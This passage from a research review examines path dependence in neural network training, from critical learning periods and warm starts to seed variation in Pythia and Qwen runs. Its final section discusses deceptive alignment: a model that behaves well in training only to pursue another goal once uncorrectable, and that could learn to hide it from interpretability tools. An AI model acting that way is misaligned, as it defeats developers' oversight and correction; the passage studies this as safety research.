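Even then, the same feature may dominate in every run. The ordinary networks in the Coloured MNIST experiment scored 23.7 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points over ten runs. If one of them had relied on shape and scored about 70 per cent, the standard deviation would have been about 15 points. All ten networks therefore relied on colour, so on this task starvation produced a consistent bias and no visible dependence on the seed.

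Starvation can make training runs diverge from one another when the network learns two features at nearly the same speed, so that chance decides which comes first, or when someone gives one feature a head start. Most of the relevant experiments use a deliberate head start, and what happened to the later feature varied widely.

### Critical learning periods

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tested whether image classifiers could recover from early training on blurred images. They first trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs that had been blurred by shrinking them to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging them again. They then trained the networks on sharp photographs for 160 passes, as many as the comparison network received. If the blurred phase had lasted more than 40 to 60 passes, the final network was much worse, with up to three times the comparison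 network's error.

In a second experiment they blurred the photographs for 40 passes at different points in an otherwise normal run. The network was most sensitive to the blurring at around pass 30, while it was still improving quickly. Blurring much later had little or no effect.

The damage seems to come from the network's continued reliance on coarse features it learned from the blurred photographs. Lost training time does not explain it, because replacing the photographs with random noise, which could teach the network nothing about objects, did less harm than blurring them. Turning the photographs upside down or shuffling the labels did no lasting harm. Achille and colleagues estimated how much each layer mattered by measuring how strongly small changes to its weights affected the output. In a normally trained network, the middle layers mattered most. After 100 passes through blurred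 photographs, the upper layers mattered most, and they still did after the network switched to sharp ones.

The measured gradients do not support gradient starvation as the explanation for this, despite the resemblance. If the coarse features had left too little error to learn from, the impaired networks should have had unusually small gradients. Achille and colleagues found no clear trend in gradient size, with or without the blur, and no relation between gradient size and sensitivity.

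The result also does not fit well with the idea of two stable solutions separated by a ridge. The damage increased smoothly with the length of the blur, whereas a network pushed towards a bad solution should either end up there or escape completely. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network crosses narrow, sharply curved regions of the loss while it learns its features, then enters a flat region where it can no longer reorganise. This plausibly explains their curvature measurements, but they did not test it by moving a network back across a sharply curved region.

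The critical period also appeared with a constant step size and with Adam. Weight decay made it longer and less sharp but did not remove it. In the linear road-sign model, weight decay removes the effect of training history, so the difference must come from the changing features of a deep network.

According to *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), the effect does not require nonlinear units. This is consistent with the unique-minimum argument, because the output of a deep linear network is linear in its input but not in its weights, which multiply one another across layers as they do in the two-route model. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that earlier work places critical periods early in training without identifying the exact pass, and addresses how to find that pass during training.

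### Warm starts

Early training can do damage even when the early data are perfectly good. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on a random half of a data set until they stopped improving, and then on the whole set. They compared these warm-started networks with others trained on the whole set from random weights. The table gives accuracy on new pictures, in per cent, for networks trained with Adam. (CIFAR-100 has 100 categories of photographs, and SVHN consists of photographed house numbers.)

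| Data set | Start | ResNet-18 | Three-layer network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | random | 78.0 | 39.4 | 33.8 |
| | warm | 74.4 | 36.1 | 33.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | random | 41.4 | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| | warm | 35.0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| SVHN | random | 93.6 | 76.7 | 22.4 |
| | warm | 93.5 | 69.4 | 22.2 |

Logistic regression is a linear model with a convex loss, and the warm start did it no significant harm, as the theory predicts. Deep networks generally did worse on ordinary test pictures after a warm start, even though they fitted the training data just as well. The warm-started networks and those trained from scratch finished on the same data with the same architecture and objective, so the difference is clearly path dependence. A few passes over the first half of the data were enough to cause some of the damage. The size of the gap in normal practice is less certain, because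 Ash and Adams used neither data augmentation nor a step-size schedule.

They also tried many combinations of batch size and step size. Some warm-started networks matched networks trained from random weights, but took about as long to train. The final weights of these warm-started networks correlated little with their starting weights, which suggests that they had recovered by forgetting the first phase.

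The role of starvation is unclear here. During the second phase, the examples the network had already seen produced much smaller gradients than the new ones, as expected if their residuals were small. But the new half of the data supplied plenty of gradient, and the network still generalised worse than a fresh one. A penalty on overconfident outputs should keep the residuals from becoming so small, but fresh networks trained with the same penalty still did better.

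The remedy Ash and Adams found raises the residual. Before the second phase, they multiply every weight by a number below 1 and add a little noise. In a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no constant terms, multiplying the weights by 0.6 multiplies the output by $0.6^3$, or 0.216. A margin of 6 becomes 1.3, and the residual rises from 0.0025 to 0.21 without changing the chosen class. The remedy balanced the gradients from old and new data and closed most or all of the gap in several settings. However, smaller weights also make each training step larger relative to the weights, and the noise often helped, so the remedy's success does not show that the small residual caused the gap.

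### Ossification

Pretraining can have a similar cost in language models. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, compared transformers trained on Python code from random weights with others that they had first trained on ordinary text. They measured the benefit of pretraining as $D_T$, the additional Python that a fresh model would have needed to do as well. When Python was scarce, this fitted the formula

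$$\frac{D_T}{D_F}=\frac{19{,}000\,N^{0.38}}{D_F^{0.82}}$$

where $D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and $N$ is the number of weights. The benefit can be enormous. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining was worth roughly 1,000 times as much Python as the model saw. Ten times as much Python reduces this multiple by a factor of about 6.6.

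Under the formula, the benefit of pretraining shrinks but never becomes negative. With abundant Python data, though, small pretrained models did worse than small models trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues estimated how much Python a model of each size needs to reach 99 per cent of the performance that unlimited data would give, and found that small pretrained models could not match those trained from scratch even with 10 or 100 times that amount. They call this ossification, and compare pretraining to a bad set of starting weights from which the model has trouble recovering.

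This result is good evidence that a long first phase can limit a small transformer, but a commenter on the 2022 post went too far in citing it as proof of high path dependence in current networks. Hernandez and colleagues used training settings chosen for learning text from random weights. They did not investigate whether better settings would allow recovery, and they wrote that large models might behave differently. They also did not examine the models' features, so starvation is only one possible explanation.

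*Uncovering Neural Scaling Laws in Molecular Representation Learning* (2023) suggests that ossification also occurs in networks that classify molecules, because the advantage of pretraining diminished as the fine-tuning data grew. This is weaker evidence, because pretraining would matter less with more data even if it did nothing to stop the network from adapting.

### Loss of plasticity

A network that learns many tasks one after another can gradually lose its ability to learn new ones. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) demonstrates a severe case with thousands of successive tasks built from ImageNet photographs. This loss differs from forgetting because the network may still do well on old tasks.

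*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways gradient descent can become trapped. Units can freeze, as dead ReLU units do, or they can become clones of each other. If two units have the same incoming and outgoing weights, they respond identically to every input and receive identical updates, so they remain copies and together can learn only what one unit could. The paper proves a more general version in which whole groups of units stay identical under SGD or Adam, whatever the task.

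Here a later feature can be lost in the strict sense, because no amount of ordinary training brings back the missing unit. Starvation isn't the cause, since the error on the new task may be large. To test the theory, Joudaki and colleagues widened a trained network by copying its units and then continued training. The copies stayed identical under ordinary training but separated under dropout or noisy gradients. In a simple network, adding noise 1 per cent the size of the gradient at a single step was enough to start the separation. A vision transformer also left the state in which the copies were identical, but did not move far from it. Because the researchers created the copies themselves, the test shows how persistent this state is, but not how often normal training leads to it.

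*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and empirical evidence that deep linear networks do not lose plasticity, although they do have critical periods. Early training can therefore have a lasting effect on a network that remains able to learn new tasks.

### Features that are present but unused

A network may not use a feature in its answers even when its internal layers have learned that feature well. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested for this by replacing the last layer of a trained network and fitting the new one on a small set of examples without the misleading correlation, while the other layers stayed frozen. The new last layer recovered the better feature, which it could not have done if the first round of training had prevented the network from learning it.

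On Waterbirds, the worst group's accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, and on CelebA from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent. A leading method that uses group labels throughout training reached similar accuracies, 91.4 and 88.9 per cent. The worst group's accuracy rose less on sentence pairs from MNLI, from 65.9 to 74.7 per cent.

In another test, Kirichenko and colleagues removed every exception from the Waterbirds training data, so that the background always matched the bird. This should make starvation most severe. The network scored only 38.4 per cent on the worst group, but 94 per cent when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5 per cent. The class scores for a picture were also close to the sum of the scores for its background and its bird, as in the road-sign model, which adds colour and shape.

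These networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they probably had good bird features before the misleading backgrounds could starve those features. The researchers therefore also trained networks from random weights on images whose top half was a handwritten 0 or 1 and whose bottom half was a harder picture that also identified the class. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied on the top half and had 0 per cent accuracy on the worst group. But a new classifier fitted to their last internal layer could still identify the bottom half accurately when it was another digit or an item of clothing.

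The exception was the combination of digits with photographs of cars and trucks that Shah and colleagues had used. When the digit always predicted the correct label, a new classifier could not recover the photograph's class with high accuracy. It could when the digit was wrong for even 1 per cent of the training pictures. Complete starvation of a feature therefore seems to require a perfect shortcut and a large difference in difficulty between the two features. A feature can have no effect on a network's answers under much broader conditions.

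The success of retraining also fits the argument about unique minima. With the lower layers frozen, fitting the last layer is a convex problem, and a strictly convex penalty on the new weights gives it a single minimum, so the result doesn't depend on the old last layer. Any remaining effect of history must be in the features below it. Such an effect appears in ImageNet classifiers. Retraining the last layer of one on pictures without reliable textures increased its tendency to classify by shape from 21.4 to 34.0 per cent, while training a whole network on those pictures from the start gave 81.4 per cent.

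### Features learned in a different order

Even when a network learns two features equally well, the order in which it learns them can affect how strongly it represents them. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on strings of 32 binary inputs. One output was trained to give the value of a single input, which is easy, and another to give whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which is hard. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature explained far more of the variation in the last hidden layer than the hard one.

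The network learns the easy feature first, so that feature may dominate because of its head start or its simplicity. To separate the two explanations, Lampinen and colleagues first trained networks on the hard feature alone and then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap between the features but did not close it. However, a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, and a simple measurement may miss some of them. When the researchers counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first but remained large in those that had learned both together. The order of learning therefore affects the representation, but it accounts for only part of the difference.

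Gradient starvation in its usual form cannot explain this. Each feature had its own output and its own loss, so learning one did not reduce the error on the other. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues call this cooperative pressure, which is almost the opposite of starvation.

The weaker feature was still functional. Adding a suitable pattern to the activations changed the network's answer about that feature without affecting its answer about the easy one, and this took a smaller change than the easy feature required. This suggests that weakly represented features might be more vulnerable to disturbance, though the experiment did not test this in ordinary use. CKA could also easily miss such features.

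The feature a network learns first is not always the one it represents most strongly. Residual networks trained to report the colour, texture and shape of objects learned colour fastest but represented shape most strongly. Image classifiers without residual connections favoured colour. With dropout, networks trained with Adam could end up slightly favouring the hard feature. The follow-up *Representation biases* (2025) repeats the conclusion that learning order explains part of the effect, and cites similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

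### Early strategies that give way

The clearest evidence against permanent starvation comes from cases where a later solution replaces one that already works. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) built artificial data on which a transformer can predict correctly using either of two strategies. It can use examples in its input (in-context learning) or associations stored in its weights during training (in-weights learning).

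In-context learning appeared first, then faded and gave way to in-weights learning while the training loss continued to fall. This pattern held across a range of model sizes and datasets. In-weights learning could still develop because the early strategy left enough error, or enough of some other pressure, to drive it. A run stopped early would have ended with in-context learning, so the length of training determined which strategy the finished model used.

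*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) analyses this change with a small mathematical model in which the strategies both compete and cooperate, so an early strategy can help its successor as well as hold it back. The model also suggested that the data caused the long-run preference for the slower strategy. When the experimenters made the examples in the context match the one the transformer had to classify, that preference disappeared and in-context learning persisted. Being learned first was therefore not enough to make a strategy last on this task.

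## Do language models trained alike end up different?

Few groups pretrain the same language model more than once, because each run is expensive. Pythia, a family of open language models, is an exception. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues added 45 runs to the family, bringing the total to ten for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights). All the runs used the same English documents and the same settings. A new seed changed the starting weights and the order of the text. It also changed where the text was cut into passages of equal length, because the training program shuffled the documents before cutting them.

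### Similar scores, different answers

Models of the same size scored about equally well on multiple-choice tests, whatever the seed. They agreed much less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. With four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models agree on 62.5 per cent of the questions. The early peak probably does not reflect a shared skill. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models begin with the same wrong default answer.

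At step 10,000, a run's agreement with its own final answers was also only about 0.5, so its answers at that stage predicted its final answers no better than another finished run's answers did.

Models with nearly equal losses can show the same kind of disagreement. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the losses of 300-million-parameter models with different seeds had a standard deviation of only about 0.008. Combining several of these models improved on a single one, which suggests that they made partly different errors.

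Van der Wal and colleagues also trained small classifiers to read grammar, sentiment and topic from the models' internal activations. The classifiers did about equally well for every seed at a given model size, so the runs had learned similar amounts of this information. The runs might still encode it differently. The study measured how far representations moved between successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model) within a run, not how far they differed between seeds.

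Two of the ten largest models did much worse than the rest, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. These two models look more like accidents of optimisation than alternative solutions. Statistics of their weights, such as overall size and spread, departed from the usual sequence long before their scores fell, but these statistics did not reliably predict a run's final accuracy until at least step 120,000.

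### Diverging while improving

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that Pythia models give to every possible next token. They used five seeds of each size and 4,662 tokens of text. If two models give a token $s$ the probabilities $p_1(s)$ and $p_2(s)$ in some context, their Kullback–Leibler divergence is

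$$\sum_s p_1(s)\log\frac{p_1(s)}{p_2(s)}$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

For the first 16 steps, all the models gave every token nearly the same probability. Between steps 16 and 256, they became much more alike as they learned how common each token is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they started to use context. The loss fell throughout training, so the models were getting closer to the true distribution even while they diverged from one another. After step 2,000, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had begun.

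A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two models are trained on two contexts, each with one correct next word and one wrong one, and both models start by giving every word a probability of 0.5. Model 1 first learns to give the correct word a probability of 0.9 in the first context, and model 2 does the same in the second. Each model's average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.40, while the divergence between them rises from 0 to 0.44. Once each model has also learned the other context, its loss is 0.11 and the divergence is back to zero. If each model has the capacity to learn only one context, the divergence remains. The same period of divergence can therefore lead to either a shared solution or a lasting difference.

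Models trained with different seeds agreed most on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they ended training further apart than they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same phases on a test of grammar. They caution that the step size was still rising during the fastest early changes, which may have affected the pattern.

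### Runs that split into successes and failures

Averages over a few seeds can hide two distinct groups of networks. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, looked for such groups by training small transformers with hundreds of seeds at each size. One task was to add two numbers, writing the digits of the answer in reverse order. The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. The other task was to count from one number to another, with sequences of up to 30 numbers in training and 60 in the test.

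At the smallest sizes, no network could add the longer numbers. Above a threshold of three layers, or two attention heads per layer, the results split into a group that mostly failed and a group that did well. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a single size. Someone who trained one network at each size might therefore see a sudden breakthrough, a smooth improvement or an erratic curve, depending on the random seeds.

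On the counting task, widening a four-layer network could even lower the average accuracy. Fewer runs succeeded, although those that did succeed kept improving.

An all-or-nothing score can create two groups artificially, since a single wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues used a measure that changes smoothly, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, and still found two groups.

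They also extended the earlier experiment on forming questions, using 80 seeds and twice as many training steps. In one mixture, 90 per cent of the copied statements favoured the hierarchical rule. Most three-layer networks scored around 70 per cent, applying neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent, and some scored 0. The larger networks were individually more consistent but differed more from one another, so increasing network size does not always make runs more similar.

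### The Qwen experiments

For larger models, Zhao and colleagues started from two pretrained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, instead of repeating pretraining. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then continued training all the weights on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They describe this as a way to simulate independent runs. However, the runs of each model started with most of the same pretrained weights, like the fine-tuned classifiers that fell into clusters, so the results do not show how much separately pretrained Qwen models would differ.

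When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most of the smaller models scored close to zero. At 10 per cent, the 80 runs split into one group scoring near zero and another scoring 25 per cent or higher. Above 20 per cent, every run scored about 25 per cent or better. Since guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, the gap between the groups mainly reflects whether a model had learned to answer in the required format. The groups also appeared in the distribution of MMLU loss across runs, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that this distribution had a single peak. The distribution of ordinary training loss had one smooth peak.

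Zhao and colleagues attribute the split to skills competing for a model's limited capacity. A small model cannot learn everything in its data equally well, and the seed influences which skills it learns better. If so, models should be more likely to learn the answer format when they are larger or trained on more MMLU questions, as Zhao and colleagues observed.

These observations also fit a simpler explanation. More MMLU questions provide more gradient towards the right format, so models should learn it sooner even without competition. The comparison between sizes is also confounded by training length. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the data, all the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored about 25 per cent or better, but they had trained for five passes through the data and the smaller models for only two. Checking whether the models that failed at MMLU were better at predicting news would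 test directly for competition.

### When the skill appears

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed the Pythia runs through training to see when each one acquired a skill. They studied all five sizes, with ten seeds each, on four tasks:

- copying the last item of a repeated string
- completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text
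- continuing a numbered list
- choosing the right name, such as Mary in a sentence where John gives her something

They used one prompt for each task and counted the skill as learned at the first checkpoint where the correct token was the model's most likely answer. In all four tasks, the probability of the correct token stayed low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The jump came at different times for different seeds, and usually earlier in larger models.

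In the copying task, the jump coincided with changes in several attention heads. One head began attending to the previous token, and another to the place in the earlier string that the model had to copy from. Both had previously spread their attention almost evenly. To test whether such changes caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint could already do much of the remaining computation and mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

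Every run at 160 million and 410 million parameters eventually solved the copying prompt, so their early failures were temporary. Some smaller models still failed when training ended. In the task with names, most seeds still failed often even at about the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters).

Testing on a single prompt may overstate how much the runs agree. Baherwani and colleagues also tested the 410-million-parameter models on several copying prompts, and list seven seeds that solved all of them. The heads that mattered varied from prompt to prompt, more for some seeds than for others. In one run, 10 of the 22 heads that mattered for any prompt mattered for all of them, while in another only 2 of 30 did.

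*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) reports more consistent timing for heads that attend to the previous token. In Pythia models from 14 million to 410 million parameters, strong attention to the previous token usually appeared around step 1,000 and grew along almost the same curve for every seed of a given size. Trott had few checkpoints after that step, so the later part of the comparison is coarse. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) argues that models' behaviour also develops consistently.

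In the smallest models, the heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others. Swapping heads between layers generally changes the network's function, so this is more than a difference in labelling. The difference resembles Hebbar and Hubinger's example of a fact that one model stores in the second layer and another in the third. But Trott examined only where the heads attended and did not test what they contributed to the models' predictions.

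### Lasting alternatives or different arrival times

If seeds only affect when a skill arrives, runs can still look permanently divided when training stops. Suppose that a run has the same small chance of acquiring the skill at every step, with an average wait of $\tau$ steps. The share of runs without it after $T$ steps is

$$e^{-T/\tau}$$

With an average wait of 50,000 steps, about 6 per cent of runs would still lack the skill at step 143,000. With an average wait of 150,000 steps, about 39 per cent would lack it, and doubling the training would reduce this to 15 per cent. If some runs had instead settled into a lasting alternative, the share without the skill would stop falling before it reached zero. Testing only the finished models cannot show whether the runs without the skill are still waiting to learn it or have settled into an alternative.

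In Baherwani and colleagues' artificial tasks, the delay could be extreme. In one, a transformer had to find a short window of relevant symbols in a longer sequence. Lengthening the sequence increased the delay, and for the longest sequences the network had made no progress after 10,000 steps. When the experimenters nudged the attention scores towards the right window, the network learned almost at once. In another task, networks trained from different seeds learned the parts of a fixed pattern in different orders. More attention heads also shortened the delay, perhaps because each head searches separately for a useful pattern, which would explain why larger models acquire skills sooner.

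A run that lacks an ability may still learn it later if the lack causes errors on its training data. A Pythia model that cannot copy predicts less accurately whenever its training text repeats a string, so gradient descent keeps pushing it towards copying. Gradient descent also keeps pushing a Qwen model to learn how to answer MMLU questions, since its training data includes such questions. In both cases, the failing runs could plausibly have learned the ability with more training, and the Qwen runs were short.

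The networks that failed on longer additions had already converged on the shorter ones, and in the grammar task the linear rule answers every training question correctly. Neither kind of network therefore gets much signal from the task to change its solution. These results are better evidence that different seeds can lead to lasting alternatives, although Zhao and colleagues did not continue training the failed networks to check whether their solutions would last.

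A small model that learns late would not necessarily catch up with more training. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every model size except the largest. The step size also shrinks towards the end of a Pythia run, which makes late changes less likely than the formula implies.

### Traces of the seed in finished models

Language models with the same skills can still differ in ways that depend on their random seeds. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three one-billion-parameter models on identical data, changing only the seed. The models' test scores were nearly identical, but a classifier identified which model had written a text 46.1 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. When only the starting weights differed, the figure was 39.9 per cent. The order of the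 data affected word frequencies more than the starting weights did, though this effect seemed to shrink in longer runs. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that random starting weights already make certain tokens more likely, and that these biases remain detectable throughout later training.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, fine-tuned one model to prefer a particular animal and had it generate lists of numbers. They then filtered the lists, trained a second model on them and measured whether it had picked up the preference. Earlier theory suggests that the preference transfers best when the two models began pretraining from the same weights, because the same update then moves both in similar directions. The table shows how often the second model's preference exceeded that of every control model, and the median increase in those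 cases.

| Models | Same before pretraining | Share of runs | Median increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| | data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| | neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | starting weights only | 37% | 2.1 |
| | training texts only | 48% | 3.4 |
| | neither | 37% | 2.5 |

In Pythia, sharing starting weights made a large difference even after full pretraining on differently ordered data. In OLMo, sharing starting weights made no such difference, and sharing the training texts mattered more. The OLMo models that shared starting weights had trained on different texts, which is a larger change than a new order and may have removed more of the starting weights' influence.

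### Larger models

There is less evidence for models above one billion parameters, and it is mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy still varied substantially when only the starting weights changed. The loss and accuracy on one benchmark, HellaSwag, were relatively stable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), by contrast, three seeds had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The two results are compatible because an average over many tests can stay steady while scores on individual tests vary.

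Van der Wal and colleagues mention a larger set of ten 7-billion-parameter models by Madaan and colleagues, but its checkpoints are not public. Frontier models are far larger, and companies rarely train the same one twice.

The Pythia results suggest that two frontier models trained alike would both acquire elementary skills such as copying. This is less certain for skills that models of a given size can only just learn, because Zhao and colleagues found that runs diverged on those skills. The Pythia results are weak evidence about cases where two strategies fit the training data equally well, since in the grammar task the larger networks were the ones that split between strategies. Frontier models are also trained further after pretraining, and experiments that disturbed pretrained models suggest that fine-tuning has its own sensitive period.

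*Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that measuring the effect of the seed takes too much compute for large models, and proposes measuring how much scores vary among the last few checkpoints of one run instead. This is a sensible way to judge whether a small difference in test scores is more than noise, but it cannot reveal an alternative solution that another seed would have found. For example, if a run had learned the linear grammar rule, all its last checkpoints would apply that rule.

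## What path dependence would change for safety work

AI safety researchers became interested in path dependence because they worried about deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training only because good behaviour serves some other goal, which it would pursue openly once its developers could no longer correct it. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, an edited talk transcript, Hubinger (2022) points out that such a model would look the same in training as one that shares its developers' aims, so which of the two emerges depends on the inductive biases of training. Because researchers understand these biases poorly, Hubinger considers both a high and a low path dependence scenario.

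### Two arguments for the same conclusion

Both scenarios assume that the training tasks are varied enough that a model can do well only by fully understanding what its developers want. For example, an agent that always finds a gold coin at the right-hand edge of a game may simply learn to go right, but moving the coin exposes the mistake. Hubinger considers three kinds of model that would pass every such test:

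- an internally aligned model, which has the developers' goal as its own
- a corrigibly aligned model, which aims to do whatever the developers want and uses its knowledge of the world to find out what that is
- a deceptively aligned model, which has a different long-term goal and behaves well so that training leaves that goal alone

For the case of high path dependence, Hubinger compares the routes to these models by how many changes each needs and how much each change improves performance. Early in training, a model has only rough proxies for the goal, such as a crude coin detector. To become internally aligned, it would have to perfect these proxies before learning that it was in training. He thinks this is unlikely for a complex goal, because refining the proxies brings diminishing returns while learning about the world still improves performance. The model's knowledge of what training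 rewards would therefore become more complete than its proxies.

Gradient descent could close this gap by replacing the proxies with a pointer to that knowledge, which would make the model corrigibly aligned. But the pointer has to be exactly right. It may pick out the wrong thing, as when a duckling that follows the first thing it sees ends up following a person, and correcting such errors takes many more steps. The deceptive route takes fewer steps. If gradient descent turns an existing proxy into a long-term goal, such as collecting coins forever, the model can work out that it should behave well for now, and it then acts on everything it knows about what training rewards.

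In Hubinger's account, the goal then "crystallizes" because changing it would no longer improve performance. This resembles gradient starvation, since good behaviour has removed the error that could have corrected the goal. Hubinger makes a possibly important exception for regularisation. In grokking, weight decay removed an early solution after the error had almost gone, but in the two-route model with three weights per route, it stopped a more efficient solution from replacing the early one.

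If path dependence is low, the fixed inductive biases of training determine which solution it reaches. Hubinger assumes that all three models need much the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ mainly in how much information their goals take to specify. An internally aligned model needs a full description of what the developers want, and a corrigibly aligned one needs an accurate pointer to it. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, so a bias towards simplicity favours it.

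A preference for fast computation would favour the other two kinds of model over the deceptive one, which has to do extra reasoning to work out that it should behave well. But Hubinger expects such a preference to make models perform worse. He cites an experiment that compared translation models of different sizes, where those just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new data.

He therefore expected deception by default in both scenarios, and he thought low path dependence slightly more likely. Asked for numbers, he guessed a 90 per cent chance that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in complex environments would eventually produce deceptive alignment if developers kept scaling it up, and a 70 per cent chance for language modelling. He asked readers not to take these figures too seriously.

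### Objections to the arguments

Robert Kirk, who also commented on the later path-dependence post, disputed both arguments. He argued that a model can have long-term goals only if it can represent and plan for the long term, so the supposedly short deceptive route may need substantial new abilities. He also doubted that a large gap would open between a model's knowledge and its proxies. A model probably learns what training rewards because it uses that knowledge to choose its actions, so its goals should improve along with its knowledge.

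Kirk objected to the simplicity argument by pointing out that a deceptive model also has to represent what the developers want in order to imitate good behaviour. An aligned model could point to the same representation. If a model represents a million concepts, pointing to any one of them takes about 20 bits, whether or not it is the developers' goal.

This largely answers the claim that the aligned goal takes longer to describe, but Hubinger also argues from the number of possible models. If 1,000 of those concepts could serve as a deceptive goal and only one matches what the developers want, deceptive models have an advantage of about 10 bits. Counting models this way predicts the outcome only if training selects solutions roughly in proportion to their number, as the Bayesian-sampler account proposes.

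David Johnston questioned whether the first argument involves path dependence. He read it as assuming that each step lowers the loss over all the training data, and that training never moves between states of equal loss. With the data fixed, every ordering of the examples would then give the same sequence of updates. Real training departs from the first assumption, because the gradient of a batch depends on the batches before it. But Johnston is right that the argument gives no reason for runs to differ, since Hubinger describes a single most likely route, which every run might take. The argument does require early goals to persist, but that could happen even if every seed produced the same goals.

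Another commenter asked why the route described in the first argument would not also lead to deception if path dependence were low. A reply suggested that gradient descent might take that route and still reach an aligned model later. That would require some pressure, and if the deceptive model already behaves perfectly, only regularisation or new training data could provide it.

### Do checks during training remain valid?

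Hebbar and Hubinger describe several practical consequences of path dependence. One is that developers could examine a model while it is still simple enough to understand, and trust the result later. For example, developers might check what goal the model has or whether it answers questions honestly.

If training settles into stable states, such a check is useful once the run has entered one. Most of the BERT networks moved towards the centre of their cluster during fine-tuning, which suggests that a run can enter a stable state early. But the check has to identify the network's internal state, because the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied still behaved as if they had only memorized their training data while a second circuit was forming.

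Starvation gives a weaker guarantee. The dominant feature stays dominant only while little error remains to train other features, and sometimes it loses its advantage even then, as it eventually did under weight decay in the linear road-sign model. New tasks can also strengthen a starved feature by producing new errors that train it. This is a serious limitation for the case that Hebbar and Hubinger care about most, in which a system learns its goals on simple factory tasks and later becomes far more capable. Researchers checking for starvation should therefore look for weak features as well as the dominant one, and consider which later data would strengthen them.

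Hubinger gives a separate reason to inspect models early, which is that a model that is not yet deceptive has no reason to hide anything from interpretability tools. He expects that training a deceptive model not to show deception would make it better at hiding. Developers may also be unable to produce the inputs on which a deceptive model would misbehave, so testing its behaviour would not be enough. These points favour early inspection even if path dependence is modest, but an early correction still has to last through the rest of training.

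### Do early interventions last?

If a network's alternative states are stable, an intervention has to be strong enough to push it over the ridge between them, as in the two-route model. Hebbar and Hubinger worry that training on difficult examples midway through a run might add only "shallow patches" that later training erases. Repeating a weak intervention may not help if the network returns to its old state each time. It is more useful to detect the state early, when a much smaller push can change it, and to restart the run if necessary.

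If gradient starvation causes the path dependence, developers can instead control which feature the network learns first. They could delay examples in which a misleading feature predicts the answer, or include enough exceptions to keep the error large. A comment on Hubinger's talk shows how much the data can matter. Image classifiers often rely on texture, and the commenter attributed this to a common training procedure that crops pictures so tightly that the shapes disappear. He wrote that networks learn to use shape when the crops are looser.

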